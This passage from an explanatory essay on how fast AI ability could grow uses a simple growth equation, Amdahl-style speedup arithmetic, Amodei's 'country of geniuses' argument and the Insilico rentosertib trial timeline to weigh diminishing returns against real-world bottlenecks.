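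| Physical and mathematical limits | It is computation in a finite universe | Little could, but the limits may be too remote to matter | Ceiling, perhaps a very high one |
| Context critique, as a claim about forecasts | It needs a background that grows more slowly than computing | Rapid gains at real work with little new experience of it | Delay |
| Context critique, as a claim of impossibility | It needs a background that machines can never have | A machine that does the work anyway | Ceiling |

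### A growth model with and without a cap

A simple model shows how diminishing returns differ from a lack of context. It is an illustration, and the numbers are not estimates. Let A be the ability of AI and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Ability then grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^φ × R^λ

The exponent φ measures how present ability affects the ease of further progress. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.8, doubling the effort produces only 74 percent more progress. The constant k sets the units of time.

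Suppose φ = 0.5 and AI does all the research, so R equals A. The exponents then add up to 1.3, and each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.7 months and the third 7.9. Ability grows a thousandfold in 4.7 years and would become infinite after 5.3 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that probably nobody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the model must fail before then. Still, it could fit well over a large range of abilities.

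Diminishing returns change the exponents. The faster ideas get harder to find, the lower φ is. With φ = 0.1, the exponents add up to 0.9, and each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before. Ability then grows without exploding or reaching a ceiling, and it still increases a thousandfold in about 14 years.

The context critique limits how fast R can grow without changing the exponents. Suppose research is useful only in proportion to the AI's experience of the real world, which grows by 10 percent a year. Then R can't grow faster than 10 percent a year, however many automated researchers there are. In the long run, A grows at λ / (1 − φ) times the growth rate of R. That ratio is 1.6, so ability ends up growing by about 16 percent a year. With this limit, ability has grown only about ninefold by the time it would otherwise have become infinite.

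The same equation can represent a shortage of chips. If computing power is the cap and grows 3.75-fold a year, the cap has almost no effect at first, because ability takes more than four years to catch up with it. Growth then settles towards about eightfold a year.

| Version | φ | Cap on R | Time to grow a thousandfold | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 0.5 | None | 4.7 years | Infinite after 5.3 years |
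| Stronger diminishing returns | 0.1 | None | 14 years | Each doubling takes 7% longer |
| Limited experience | 0.5 | Grows 10% a year | 28 years | 16% a year |
| Limited computing | 0.5 | Grows 3.75-fold a year | 4.7 years | About eightfold a year |

Researchers could test the two explanations separately. They could measure diminishing returns by tracking how much effort each new gain takes. They could look for a cap by adding automated thinking while holding real-world experience fixed, then checking whether progress speeds up. A failure at research doesn't by itself show that there is a cap. In Epoch AI's test, for instance, the models had plenty of computing power for experiments but used it badly.

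The model is unfair to the proponents in one respect, because it assumes that AI never learns to get more out of each experience. If an AI with four times the ability instead learned twice as much from the same experience, the cap would rise with the square root of ability, and long-run growth would be 114 percent a year instead of 16. If learning improved only slightly faster, by more than 54 percent with each doubling of ability, growth would run away again despite the cap. The result depends heavily on how much a more intelligent system can learn from a given amount of evidence, and nobody has measured this for systems well above the human level.

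### Can intelligence get round the slow parts?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) accepts much of the context critique but still expects enormous change. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would hold it back. He wants to measure "the marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more gets done when the workers are smarter. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares this to an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics.

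For biology, Amodei estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. We can compare this with a formula that engineers use for computers. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, and the rest runs k times faster, the whole runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Suppose the rest runs 1,000 times faster. If a tenth of the work can't speed up, the whole runs about 10 times faster. If only a hundredth can't, it runs about 91 times faster. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold gain from researchers who think 1,000 times faster implies that about 2 percent of the work can't speed up.

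By the same formula, reducing the fixed part of the work can help far more than speeding up the rest. With a tenth of the work fixed, raising the speed of the rest from 1,000 times to a million times raises the overall speedup only from 9.9 times to 10. Reducing the fixed part to a hundredth, with the rest still at 1,000 times, makes the whole about nine times faster. An intelligent system would presumably notice this and work on the fixed part. It could run experiments in parallel, design instruments that give results sooner, replace some trials with simulations, or persuade a regulator to change a rule. Amodei expects the other factors to hold intelligence back severely at first and intelligence to find more and more ways round them over time, though never round the laws of physics.

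This is the best reply to the context critique, because it accepts that background conditions matter and denies only that they stay fixed. But some ways around a bottleneck need the same thing that is scarce. A simulated liver, for instance, has to be based on data from real ones. The speed-up would then come in stages, with a wait for data before each one.

Amodei has kept the same picture in his later work. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he puts the country of geniuses only a few years away. Genewein and colleagues similarly think AI may overcome a shortage of good training data "relatively smoothly" by learning from its own activity, in simulations and in the real world. They expect growth to bend into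 an S-curve eventually but say nobody knows when.

In drug development, we can roughly estimate how long the slow part takes. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that a Phase 3 trial had begun on September 9. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

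Insilico reported taking about 18 months to get from a biological target to a drug candidate, which it chose in early 2021. Testing and approval will therefore take about nine years. If ordinary methods would have needed four and a half years for the first stage, AI made that stage three times faster but the whole project only about 1.3 times faster. Even if the first stage had taken no time, the project would have been only 1.5 times faster.

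The calculation leaves out the benefit of choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate to half, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successful drugs, even if no trial got shorter. Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs have small effects. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients in its trial, because the number required falls with the square of the effect. Recruiting them would be much quicker, but the scarring gets worse over months and years, so doctors would still have to wait that long to see whether the drug had slowed it.
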